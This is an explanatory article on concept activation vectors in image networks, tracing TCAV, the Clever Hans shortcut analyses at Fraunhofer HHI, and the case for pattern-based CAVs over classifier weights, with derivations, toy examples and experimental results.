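# Pattern-based concept activation vectors: how Sebastian Lapuschkin's group revised the way concept directions are found in neural networks

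## Concept vectors and the search for shortcuts, 2018 to 2022

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's internal activations that represents a concept people can name, such as stripes on an animal or a band-aid in a photograph of skin. Researchers use CAVs to measure how strongly a network's output depends on a concept, and sometimes to remove that dependence. They usually get the vector by training a simple classifier to recognise the concept and taking the classifier's weights. A group in Berlin, which came to the question through its work on image classifiers that give correct answers for the wrong reasons, argues that these weights separate examples well but point partly away from the concept. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) proposed a replacement, the pattern-based CAV.

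### Activations and concept directions

An image network passes pixels through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations. A layer with $m$ neurons produces $m$ activations for each image, and we can treat these as the coordinates of a point in an $m$-dimensional space. These spaces are large. For example, a layer with 512 channels on a 14-by-14 grid gives each image 100,352 coordinates.

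A concept corresponds to a direction in this space if adding the concept to an image moves the image's point in roughly the same direction every time. Suppose someone stamps a date onto each of a thousand photographs of moles and records how the activations change. If the thousand changes are close to parallel, their common direction is the timestamp direction. Networks are not guaranteed to arrange their activations this way. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced CAVs, assumes that they do, based on earlier experiments in which linear classifiers had found meaningful directions. The Berlin group makes the same assumption.

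Matched pairs of images with and without a concept are usually unavailable, so Kim and colleagues used a method that doesn't need them. To get a CAV for "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and labels the image "striped" if the total is above zero. Its decision boundary is a flat surface in activation space. The CAV is the vector of weights, which is perpendicular to this surface and points toward the striped side.

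The recipe became popular partly because it needs few pictures, leaves the network unchanged, and can be used for concepts that are not among the labels the network was built to predict. Kim and colleagues used just thirty pictures per concept, taken from an image search engine, to show that "arms" mattered more than other concepts to one network's "dumbbell" output. They also used the classifier's accuracy on held-out pictures as a rough guide to where in the network a concept becomes readable. Colours were easy to separate at every depth, while objects and people were easier to separate in later layers. These classifiers usually separate the pictures imperfectly, with a typical accuracy of 80 to 95% according to Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) in *Explaining Explainability*. High accuracy shows that a layer carries information about the concept, but not that the weight vector points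 in the concept's direction.

### Testing with CAVs

Kim and colleagues designed the CAV for a particular measurement, Testing with CAVs (TCAV). Write $\mathbf{a}(x)$ for the activations of input $x$ at the chosen layer, $\tilde f$ for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score for some class such as "zebra", and $\mathbf{h}$ for the CAV. The sensitivity of the class score to the concept, for that one input, is

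$$S(x) = \nabla_{\mathbf{a}} \tilde f(\mathbf{a}(x)) \cdot \mathbf{h}.$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{a}} \tilde f$ lists how fast the class score rises as each activation rises. Its dot product with $\mathbf{h}$ is therefore the rate at which the score changes when the activations take a small step along the CAV. A positive value means that a little more "stripedness" makes the network's output more zebra-like. The TCAV score is the share of inputs for which this happens:

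$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X^+ : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X^+|}.$$

Pahde and colleagues compute the score over $X^+$, the set of examples that contain the concept, while Kim and colleagues computed it over all inputs of the class, such as every zebra picture. In both versions, a score near 1 means that the concept raises the output for almost every input, and a score near 0 means that it almost always lowers it. Pahde and colleagues interpret a score of about 0.5 as minimal influence.

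In a made-up example with a two-neuron layer and five concept images, the true concept direction is $\mathbf{h} = (0.8, 0.6)$. A faulty estimate, $(0.28, 0.96)$, is about 37 degrees away from it.

| Image | Gradient | Sensitivity along (0.8, 0.6) | Sensitivity along (0.28, 0.96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −0.68 |
| 3 | (3, −2) | 1.2 | −1.08 |
| 4 | (1, 0.5) | 1.1 | 0.76 |
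| 5 | (−1, 0) | −0.8 | −0.28 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive along the true direction, so the score is 0.8 and the concept counts as a positive influence. The score along the faulty direction is 0.4, so the concept appears to be mild evidence against the class, even though the network is the same. The score also doesn't depend on the size of each sensitivity, so image 2, with a sensitivity of 0.2, counts as much as image 1.

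Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even two random sets, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They trained the CAV repeatedly, typically 500 times, against different batches of random pictures, and kept a result only if a t-test showed that the scores differed significantly from 0.5. The repetition matters, for example, when the layers above the chosen one are linear. The gradient is then the same for every input, so a single CAV can score only 0 or 1, and a value of 0.5 can appear only as an average over many CAVs.

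On two widely used image classifiers, TCAV gave some unsurprising results (red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras) and some awkward ones, such as a strong link between the concept "female" and the class "apron". To test TCAV where the right answer was roughly known, Kim and colleagues built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. They trained four networks on versions of the dataset with different shares of wrong captions. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions then gave a rough measure of how much it relied on the captions. The networks used the picture to recognize cabs regardless of how many captions were wrong, but for cucumbers the balance between picture and caption shifted with the share of wrong captions. TCAV scores tracked both patterns.

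Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output, were much worse at showing people the same thing. Fifty online workers who looked at maps from two saliency methods correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The caption experiment is decent evidence for TCAV as a way to rank concepts, but weaker evidence about the vectors themselves, because a score built from signs can be correct even when the vector's direction is somewhat wrong.

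In one of the paper's examples, a network that graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina often rated mild cases one level too high. TCAV showed that the network's output for mild disease was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next level up. The doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less importance, but TCAV only measured the model's sensitivity and gave her no way to change it.

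### Clever Hans and the copyright tag

At the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin, Wojciech Samek, Sebastian Lapuschkin and their colleagues wanted something similar, for a different reason. Fraunhofer HHI lists Samek and Lapuschkin as heads of its Explainable Artificial Intelligence group, and much of the group's work concerns what it calls Clever Hans behaviour. Hans was a horse who became famous around 1900 because he seemed to do sums. He got 90% of them right by watching the questioner's reactions (Bernstein Network, 2019), and he failed when he could not see the human face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). In machine learning, a Clever Hans model is one that relies on a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right label in the training data but has no valid link to the task.

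The group's best-known case also involves horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises small patches of an image statistically and feeds the summaries to a linear classifier. The neural network was better overall, with a mean average precision of 72.12% against 59.99%, but the two scored about the same on horses, at 81.60% and 80.45%.

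The Fisher vector classifier and the neural network relied on different features to recognise horses. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag at the bottom, usually in the left corner, and the Fisher vector classifier depended heavily on it. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the picture as a horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues attributed the difference partly to design, since the Fisher vector method computes separate features for eight regions of the image, so a mark that always appears in the same corner gets its own weights. The neural network had also been pretrained on the much larger ImageNet collection, which contains many pictures of horse-like animals.

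Test scores could not have revealed this, because the test pictures carried the same tags as the training pictures. The benchmark had been widely used for years without anyone reporting the problem. More serious cases occur in medicine. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite a pneumonia detector that based its predictions on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays instead of on the lungs.

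### How SpRAy finds shortcuts

The researchers first saw the tag's role in heatmaps, which they made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, had introduced. LRP starts from the score for a class and distributes it backwards through the model. At each step it splits the relevance $R_j$ of a neuron among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

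$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j.$$

The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the final pixel values add up to the original score. In the horse pictures, much of that score went to the tag's pixels.

A heatmap explains only one prediction, and nobody can study thousands of them closely. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups. If a model classifies images as horses in several different ways, its heatmaps for those images should form separate clusters.

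1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same small size, 20 by 20 in the horse analysis.
3. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, the ones most similar to it, and record the links in a matrix $W$. With $D$ as the diagonal matrix that holds each heatmap's number of links, form the graph Laplacian $L = D - W$ and compute its eigenvalues.
4. Look for a sudden jump in the sorted eigenvalues, and inspect the clusters it indicates.

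The fourth step rests on a fact about graphs: the number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Real clusters are rarely that separate, so in practice the analyst sees a few eigenvalues close to zero and then a gap. (The published analysis used a normalised form of $L$, which allows comparison between classes with different numbers of images.)

The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps had clear gaps after the third and fourth, and the clusters corresponded to four strategies. One group of heatmaps centred on the horse and rider, and another on wooden hurdles and other features of show jumping. The other two centred on the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. The same analysis found a single main cluster in the neural network's heatmaps, and also in the raw photographs, which differ mostly in scenery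 and colour. Clustering the photographs alone would have missed the tag because it covers very few pixels. SpRAy sorts the heatmaps, but a person still has to look at each cluster and decide whether the strategy behind it is legitimate.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network. In one cluster of its aeroplane heatmaps, relevance was concentrated along the top and bottom edges. The cause was a routine preparation step that made each picture square by copying its border pixels outwards, which produced bands of plain blue when the aeroplane was in flight. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the effect by trying other kinds of padding. All of them lowered the average "aeroplane" score of real aeroplane pictures, and random noise lowered it most. The researchers did not think the network depended mainly on the borders, but an earlier manual check of heatmaps for all 20 classes had missed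 the problem. The horse analysis has since become a standard demonstration, and *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, published in January 2026, recreates it with newer tools.

### From measurement to repair

Once an analyst has used SpRAy to find a cluster of pictures that share an artifact (a spurious feature such as a tag or a timestamp), that cluster and a set of clean pictures can serve as the two sets needed to compute a CAV. SpRAy relies on heatmaps, which show where the relevant pixels are in one picture. This works for a tag in a corner but, as *Ensuring medical AI safety* (2025) notes, limits the method to well-localised biases.

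In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019; journal version 2022), Anders, Weber and colleagues combined SpRAy with CAVs. They first extended SpRAy to ImageNet, which has hundreds of classes, too many for anyone to compare eigenvalues by eye. To do this, they scored each class on how cleanly its clusters separate and ranked the classes by that score. They then used an artifact's CAV to make a trained network ignore the artifact, in a family of methods they named Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). CAVs had until then been used for measurement, where an error in the vector's direction distorted a score, but in ClArC such an error also made the repair inaccurate.

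Weber and Anders, joint first authors on that paper, also worked on the pattern-CAV. Pahde and colleagues first posted this work in February 2022 and published it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The full author list is Frederik Pahde, Maximilian Dreyer, Moritz Weckbecker, Leander Weber, Christopher Anders, Thomas Wiegand, Wojciech Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin. Anders was at Technische Universität Berlin, and the others all listed Fraunhofer HHI as an affiliation. Wiegand and Samek also belonged to the university and to BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data.

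## Why a classifier's weights miss the concept direction

### Filters and patterns in brain recordings

The argument against classifier weights comes from neuroimaging, where researchers train linear classifiers on recordings from many sensors, for example to tell whether a person is imagining moving their left or right hand. They often read the weights as a map of the brain regions involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that such a map can be badly wrong. The classifier can give a large weight to a sensor that records nothing about the task and a small weight to one that does, so a surgeon who relied on the map could remove the wrong tissue.

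Their simplest example has two sensors. Sensor 1 records the signal of interest plus a strong heartbeat, and sensor 2 records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first leaves the signal, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). The two weights are equally large, although sensor 2 records none of the signal.

In a slightly harder example, the two conditions differ by 3 units on average at sensor 1 and not at all at sensor 2, but the noise at the two sensors is correlated. Readings from sensor 1 have a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and those from sensor 2 have a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92, with weights in the proportion (1, 2). Sensor 2 gets twice the weight of sensor 1 because its readings help to cancel the noise in sensor 1.

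Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector a filter, since it extracts a signal from the data. They contrast it with a pattern, which lists how strongly the signal appears at each sensor. A brain-computer interface only has to decode the person's state accurately, so a filter suits it, but the surgeon needs the pattern. For linear models there is a simple conversion: multiply the filter by the covariance matrix of the data, which records how strongly each pair of sensors varies together. In the example above,

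$$\begin{pmatrix}1.02 & -0.30\\ -0.30 & 0.15\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.42\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

so the misleading weights turn back into a vector that involves only sensor 1. (The matrix here is the covariance of the noise. The covariance of all the data gives a longer vector in the same direction.) Brain researchers use the conversion in practice. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, for example, applied it to a speech decoder to find out which areas of the cortex contributed to its decisions.

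### From sensors to neurons

In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) applied the same reasoning to image networks, where each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and so acts as a filter. They adopted the term "distractor" for the part of the data that carries no information about the desired output. For CAVs, a distractor is any variation in the activations that is not due to the concept, whether noise or another feature of the image.

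Their toy example adds a signal along (1, 0) to a distractor along (1, 1). To recover the signal exactly, the weight vector must be perpendicular to the distractor, so it points along (1, −1), 45 degrees away from the signal. The direction of the weights therefore depends mostly on the distractor, which the model has to cancel out. Rotating the distractor rotates the weights, while rotating the signal changes only their length and sign.

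Kindermans and colleagues tested whether this matters in a real network, using 50,000 pictures and the neurons of VGG-16, a standard image classifier. For each neuron, they subtracted an estimate of the signal from the neuron's inputs, then measured how well a linear model could still predict the neuron's output from the remainder, since a good estimate leaves little to predict. Estimates along the neuron's own weights worked to some extent in the first layer, but in higher layers they were hardly better than random directions. Estimates along the pattern left much less to predict. In a test of heatmaps, the researchers blanked out the patches that each method ranked as most important. The simple linear pattern performed poorly there, and only a version with separate patterns for positive and negative outputs clearly beat the alternatives. Co-author Been Kim also led the paper that introduced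 CAVs later that year, but that paper used classifier weights.

The Berlin group applied the pattern to CAVs by replacing the neuron's output with a human label for the concept. *PatClArC* (Pahde, Weber and colleagues, 2022) presented the result as an improvement to ClArC, the group's repair method. This first version consisted mostly of repair experiments on small pictures of digits and everyday objects, with further checks on ImageNet and skin photographs. It compared the new vector with only one kind of classifier, the support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest gap between two sets. It compared the vector with a known concept direction only in a two-dimensional toy example.

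The group revised the paper in February 2024 and again in May 2025. The version published at ICLR had a new title, eight authors and a broader subject. In it, Pahde and colleagues measured the angle between CAVs and the true concept direction in trained networks, compared the pattern with four kinds of classifier, tested TCAV as well as repair, and proved that classifier weights diverge from the concept direction.

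### Two regressions in opposite directions

Pahde and colleagues call a CAV taken from classifier weights a filter-CAV, and their replacement a pattern-CAV. The difference is easiest to see when both come from a regression. Let $A$ be a table of activations with one row per image and one column per neuron, and let $\mathbf t$ be the list of concept labels. The filter-CAV predicts the labels from the activations:

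$$\mathbf h_{\text{filt}}:\quad \min_{\mathbf h,\,b}\ \lVert \mathbf t - A\mathbf h - \mathbf 1 b\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf h\rVert^2.$$

The pattern-CAV predicts the activations from the labels:

$$\mathbf h_{\text{pat}}:\quad \min_{\mathbf h,\,\mathbf b}\ \lVert A-\mathbf t\,\mathbf h^{\top}-\mathbf 1\mathbf b^{\top}\rVert_F.$$

Here $b$ and $\mathbf b$ are constants, $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights, and the subscript $F$ means that the errors are squared and added up over the whole table. In the filter regression, all neurons share one equation, so a neuron that has nothing to do with the concept can get a weight for cancelling noise in another. In the pattern regression, each neuron has an equation of its own, and its entry in the vector depends only on its own activations and the labels. The solution is

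$$\mathbf h_{\text{pat}}=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(\mathbf a,t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)}.$$

For yes/no labels this is just a difference of averages. Suppose that $t$ is 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the rest, that a share $p$ of the images has the concept, and that the average activations of the two sets are $\boldsymbol\mu_+$ and $\boldsymbol\mu_-$. Then

$$\operatorname{cov}(\mathbf a,t)=p\,\boldsymbol\mu_+-p\,\bigl(p\,\boldsymbol\mu_++(1-p)\,\boldsymbol\mu_-\bigr)=p(1-p)(\boldsymbol\mu_+-\boldsymbol\mu_-).$$

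The variance of the labels is $p(1-p)$, so dividing by it leaves $\boldsymbol\mu_+-\boldsymbol\mu_-$. With labels of −1 and +1, the vector is half as long but has the same direction. An analyst can therefore compute a pattern-CAV by subtracting one set's mean activation from the other's, without training a classifier or tuning any settings. The regression form is still useful because it also accepts graded labels and extra constraints, such as a preference for vectors with few nonzero entries.

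The conversion from neuroimaging links the two vectors. Without a penalty, the filter regression has the solution $\Sigma^{-1}\operatorname{cov}(\mathbf a,t)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Multiplying both sides by $\Sigma$ gives

$$\Sigma\,\mathbf h_{\text{filt}}=\operatorname{cov}(\mathbf a,t)=\operatorname{var}(t)\,\mathbf h_{\text{pat}}.$$

The two vectors have the same direction if the distractors vary equally in all directions and without correlations. No choice of weights can cancel noise of that kind, so tilting the filter away from the concept direction does not improve it. A very strong penalty has a similar effect, because it adds a large multiple of the identity matrix to $\Sigma$, which makes the correlations matter less. This is one reason the direction of a filter-CAV depends on the penalty the analyst chooses.

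### FastCAV

Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) arrived at the same direction in *FastCAV* while looking for a faster way to compute CAVs. TCAV needs many CAVs for each concept, and some layers of recent networks have more than a million activations. FastCAV averages the activations of all the pictures, concept and random together, and takes the vector from this overall average to the average of the concept pictures. The overall average lies on the line between the averages of the two sets, so this vector has the same direction as the pattern-CAV for yes/no labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues cite the Berlin paper but do not compare FastCAV with the pattern-CAV.

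On a range of large image networks, FastCAV was on average 46.4 times faster than an SVM, and up to 63.6 times faster. It separated held-out pictures about as well, with higher accuracy than the SVM in 43.6% of cases, lower accuracy in 36.9%, and ties in the rest. In the worst case the researchers describe, at one layer of a vision transformer, FastCAV was right 55% of the time and the SVM 95%. They suspect that large gaps in the SVM's favour arise where the noise differs greatly between directions.

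The two groups defend the same vector for nearly opposite reasons. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that it is a good substitute for the SVM's weights because the two coincide under equal, uncorrelated noise, while Pahde and colleagues recommend it because the two differ under other kinds of noise. The FastCAV measurements are consistent with both views. The average cosine similarity between FastCAV and SVM vectors ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 across networks. Schmalwasser and colleagues call this high, but it corresponds to angles of 26 to 36 degrees, and an error of 37 degrees reversed the TCAV result in the five-image example above. They did not measure which vector was closer to a true concept direction.

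They did find that FastCAV was more repeatable. When they recomputed the vectors against different random pictures, the FastCAV vectors had an average similarity of 0.60 to 0.83 with one another, compared with 0.22 to 0.45 for the SVM vectors.

### Rotated noise

One of Pahde and colleagues' toy examples shows how far the weights can tilt from the concept direction. The layer has two neurons. Activations scatter around (0, 0) without the concept and around (1, 0) with it, so the true concept direction is (1, 0). Background noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and there is extra noise with variance 1 along the line $(\sin\tau,\cos\tau)$. The extra noise is perpendicular to the concept direction at $\tau=0°$ and parallel to it at 90°.

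Consider weight vectors of the form $(1, w_2)$. The average scores of the two sets differ by exactly 1 for any value of $w_2$, because the averages differ only on the first axis. But $w_2$ does affect how widely the scores spread within each set. Their variance is

$$V=\sigma^2+w_2^2\sigma^2+(\sin\tau+w_2\cos\tau)^2,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives the value with the least spread:

$$w_2=-\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2+\cos^2\tau}.$$

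With $\tau=45°$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$, this is −0.5/0.75, or about −0.67, so the preferred weight vector is (1, −0.67), about 34 degrees away from the concept. The tilt improves classification by reducing the variance of the scores from 0.75 to 0.42. A classifier with its threshold halfway between the averages then labels 78% of examples correctly instead of 72%. The difference of means is (1, 0) at every noise angle.

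| Angle of extra noise, τ | Preferred weights (σ² = 0.25) | Angle to the concept direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 0° |
| 30° | (1, −0.43) | 23° |
| 45° | (1, −0.67) | 34° |
| 60° | (1, −0.87) | 41° |
| 90° | (1, 0) | 0° |

The tilt is larger when there is less background noise. As $\sigma^2$ approaches zero, the weight vector becomes perpendicular to the extra noise, and its error approaches $\tau$ for angles below 90°.

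Pahde and colleagues also had to prove that less spread improves the quantity each classifier optimises, because classifiers do not minimise the spread directly. Logistic regression chooses the weights that maximise the total log probability of the correct labels. Each example's log probability follows a downward-bending curve as its score changes, so an unusually bad score lowers the total more than an equally unusual good score raises it. By Jensen's inequality, spreading the scores around the same average therefore lowers the expected total. The tilted vector spreads the scores less than the true concept direction does, so its expected total is higher.

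The SVM proof concerns the hard-margin version, which requires a boundary with every example on the correct side. The width of the margin depends on the examples closest to the boundary. For a weight vector $\mathbf w$ whose scores have averages $m_+$ and $m_-$ and standard deviation $s$, the expected width is

$$\frac{1}{\lVert\mathbf w\rVert}\bigl(m_+-m_--2s\,M(n)\bigr),$$

where $M(n)$ is the expected maximum of $n/2$ draws from a standard normal distribution. $M(n)$ grows without limit as the number of examples $n$ increases, so in a large enough sample the spread outweighs everything else and the tilted vector has the better margin. This proof is less convincing than the one for logistic regression. Normally distributed sets eventually overlap as the sample grows, and then no hard margin exists. The SVMs that analysts normally use for CAVs tolerate some examples on the wrong side, and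 the proof doesn't cover them.

Simulations suggest that the problem also occurs without hard margins and in more than two dimensions. Pahde and colleagues generated data with 1,024 dimensions, put the concept in one of them, and added rotated noise and 100 more distractor signals. The pattern-CAV stayed close to the true direction at every noise angle, while the SVM's vector deviated from it. In two-dimensional runs with overlapping sets, the SVM's direction also changed with the random seed. The group used a similar toy model to show that a tilted vector can give an arbitrary TCAV score.

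### Rescaled activations

Some neurons in a layer have much larger activations than others, and this affects the filter and the pattern in opposite ways. Suppose someone multiplies one neuron's activations by 1,000. A logistic regression without a penalty makes the same predictions if that neuron's weight is divided by 1,000, so its other best weights stay the same. But if adding the concept used to raise the neuron's activation by 1, it now raises it by 1,000, so the neuron's entry in the true concept direction is multiplied by 1,000.

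For example, suppose the concept direction is (1, 0), and both methods estimate it from a finite sample as (1, 0.05), which is about 3 degrees off. Multiplying the first neuron's activations by 1000 changes the concept direction to (1000, 0). The pattern-CAV becomes (1000, 0.05), which is almost aligned with it. The logistic weights become (0.001, 0.05), which is 89 degrees off, although the classifier is just as accurate as before.

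When a neuron's activations are rescaled, its entry in the pattern-CAV is multiplied by the same factor, so the vector still describes the same change in the picture, but in the new units. Pahde and colleagues call the pattern-CAV "invariant under feature scaling", which is slightly confusing because their own derivation shows that the vector changes. Analysts can reduce the scaling problem for filter-CAVs by bringing all activations to a common scale before training the classifier, a step that Pahde and colleagues say is commonly neglected.

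### Features that come with the concept

The case for the pattern-CAV rests on the assumption that distractors are uncorrelated with the concept label. To see why, suppose that the pictures also contain a second feature, that $u$ is 1 where it is present and 0 elsewhere, and that it adds $\mathbf g$ to the activations:

$$\mathbf a=\mathbf b+t\,\mathbf h+u\,\mathbf g+\boldsymbol\varepsilon.$$

If the noise $\boldsymbol\varepsilon$ has the same average in both sets, the difference of means is

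$$\boldsymbol\mu_+-\boldsymbol\mu_-=\mathbf h+\bigl[P(u=1\mid t=1)-P(u=1\mid t=0)\bigr]\,\mathbf g.$$

When the second feature is equally common in both sets, the bracket is zero and the feature doesn't affect the pattern-CAV, however strongly it affects the activations. Otherwise, part of $\mathbf g$ enters the pattern-CAV. Suppose a band-aid moves the activations along (1, 0) and a ruler moves them along (0, 1), and rulers appear in 70% of the pictures with band-aids but only 20% of the others. The pattern-CAV for "band-aid" is then (1, 0.5), which is 27 degrees away from the true direction, (1, 0).

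Collecting more pictures of the same kind would not fix this error, though it would reduce ordinary noise, which cancels only on average. With 60 pictures in each set, the estimated difference for a single neuron has a standard error of about 0.18 times that neuron's standard deviation, and these errors add up across the neurons in a layer.

Even in a simple linear model, a filter can be closer to the concept direction than the pattern-CAV when features are correlated. If the background noise in the ruler example has variance 0.25 in both directions, the filter regression gives weights proportional to (1, 0.29), which is 16 degrees from the concept direction. Rulers vary within each set as well as between the sets, and the regression gives less weight to directions that vary a lot within the sets.

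This matters especially for artifacts, because an artifact becomes a shortcut by being correlated with a class. In the skin photographs, the band-aids appear only beside one kind of benign mole, so comparing band-aid pictures with all others would mix the band-aid with whatever distinguishes those moles. In the controlled experiments of *PatClArC*, the group avoided this by computing the vector only from pictures of the affected class, but other features may still occur with the artifact inside that class. An analyst who has labels for those features could choose sets in which they are equally common, or regress the activations on all the labels at once. The regression recovers $\mathbf h$ in the model above unless the features always occur together. Pahde and colleagues left separating correlated concepts to future work.

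## Testing whether the vectors match the concept

### Three datasets with known concepts

Nobody knows the true direction of a concept in ordinary photographs, so Pahde and colleagues built three datasets in which they controlled the concept. The first uses ISIC2019, which contains 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images and to no others, so that a network could learn the timestamp as a shortcut to "melanoma". The second uses 12,611 X-rays of children's hands from the Pediatric Bone Age dataset, which the network sorts into five age groups. The researchers brightened 20% of the images in one group (92 to 137 months), a change that, unlike a timestamp, has no specific location in the image.

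For the third dataset they used FunnyBirds, a program that draws cartoon birds from separate parts. They generated ten classes with 500 training and 100 test images each. Each class has one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape or a red wing, and the program picks the other parts at random. A network has to use the defining part to classify these birds well, because the other parts don't indicate the class.

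With this control, the researchers could make two versions of the same image, $x^+$ with the concept and $x^-$ without it. They took the difference in activations, $\mathbf h_i = \mathbf a(x_i^+)-\mathbf a(x_i^-)$, as the true concept direction for image $i$. (In FunnyBirds the second version has a different part of the same kind, so the change is a swap.) They scored a CAV by its average cosine similarity with these differences:

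$$\bar a=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\mathbf h\cdot\mathbf h_i}{\lVert\mathbf h\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf h_i\rVert}.$$

They also computed the probability that a random image with the concept gets a higher score $\mathbf h\cdot\mathbf a(x)$ than a random image without it, which measures how well each CAV separates the two groups.

Pattern-CAVs aligned better with the true direction than SVM weights did at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, although the SVM weights separated the images better. The group found the same trends in six other convolutional networks and with three other kinds of classifier. Bringing the activations to a common scale helped the filter-CAVs, but they still aligned less well than the pattern-CAVs. Pattern-CAVs also stayed more accurate when the researchers used fewer timestamped images or mislabelled clean images as timestamped. The mislabelling quickly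 degraded the filter-CAVs.

### What the alignment score can show

The average of the paired differences is itself a difference of means:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\bigl[\mathbf a(x_i^+)-\mathbf a(x_i^-)\bigr]=\bar{\mathbf a}^+-\bar{\mathbf a}^-.$$

The alignment score scales each difference to length one before averaging, so the highest-scoring vector is the average of the scaled differences. If the differences have similar lengths, this is almost the same as the difference of means. A pattern-CAV is also a difference of means, computed from unmatched images. When researchers insert an artifact at random, the pattern-CAV and the highest-scoring vector estimate nearly the same quantity, so the score favours the pattern-CAV by construction, and a filter-CAV can at best score nearly as high.

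The alignment scores are still informative, because a filter-CAV would have aligned just as well if the noise in these networks were equal in all directions and uncorrelated. The gap suggests that real activations contain the kind of noise that tilts classifier weights. In several networks, the filter-CAVs were also furthest from the true direction in the neurons whose activations varied most, as expected from the rescaling argument. Using a difference of means as the true direction is reasonable for TCAV, which is meant to measure what happens when activations move as they would if someone added the concept. But someone who doubts that this is the right definition of a concept direction will not learn much from the scores.

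### TCAV with a known answer

The TCAV tests depend less on the yardstick, because they use the network's output. One test uses a toy model with two activations and weights (1, −1). The concept direction is (1, 1), so adding the concept raises both activations equally and leaves the output unchanged, which means the true sensitivity is zero. When Pahde and colleagues rotated the noise, the sensitivity along the pattern-CAV stayed at zero, while the sensitivity along the SVM's vector depended on the angle. At the noise levels in the earlier rotated-noise table, a unit-length filter-CAV would have a sensitivity with a magnitude of about 0.78 at 45 degrees, and the largest possible value is 1.41.

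The researchers plotted the sensitivity here. The TCAV score would look less tidy, because a single CAV can score only 0 or 1 in a linear model and any small error decides which. The vector (1, 0.99) has a sensitivity of 0.01 for every input and a score of 1, while (0.99, 1) has a score of 0. A pattern-CAV from a finite sample also has small errors of this kind, but they go in both directions, so the average score over many repetitions would be about 0.5. The filter-CAV's error goes in the same direction each time, so repetition would not correct it.

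In the FunnyBirds test, the network must depend on the concept. For each class, the researchers computed the TCAV score of the defining part and measured how far it was from the neutral value of 0.5. The largest possible distance is 0.5. On VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern-CAVs reached this maximum on average over the ten classes, but filter-CAVs fell short. On ResNet18, every method reached it. Most of the classifiers recognised the parts in new images with more than 90% accuracy, so poor recognition does not explain why the filter-CAVs fell short.

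Sensitivity maps suggest a reason. The last convolutional layer keeps a coarse grid of image positions, and TCAV sums the sensitivity over the whole grid. The filter-CAVs had noisy weights at positions far from the relevant part of the image. In some images of wings, the negative contributions from this noise outweighed the positive ones from the wing, so the total had the wrong sign. In ResNet18, the contributions were positive across the entire grid, so noise mattered less.

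This is the better evidence for the pattern-CAV, but the test is lenient in two ways. First, the distance from 0.5 ignores the sign, so a vector pointing in the opposite direction could also get the maximum. Second, the network has to use all ten concepts, so none of them should have scored as neutral. Without such a concept, a vector that mixed the right part with something else that raises the class score would also have passed.

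The choice of layer matters too, and this test used only the last convolutional layer. Nicolson and colleagues studied a network trained on Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes. Their classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but TCAV gave "cross" a positive influence on one class at one layer and a negative influence at the next.

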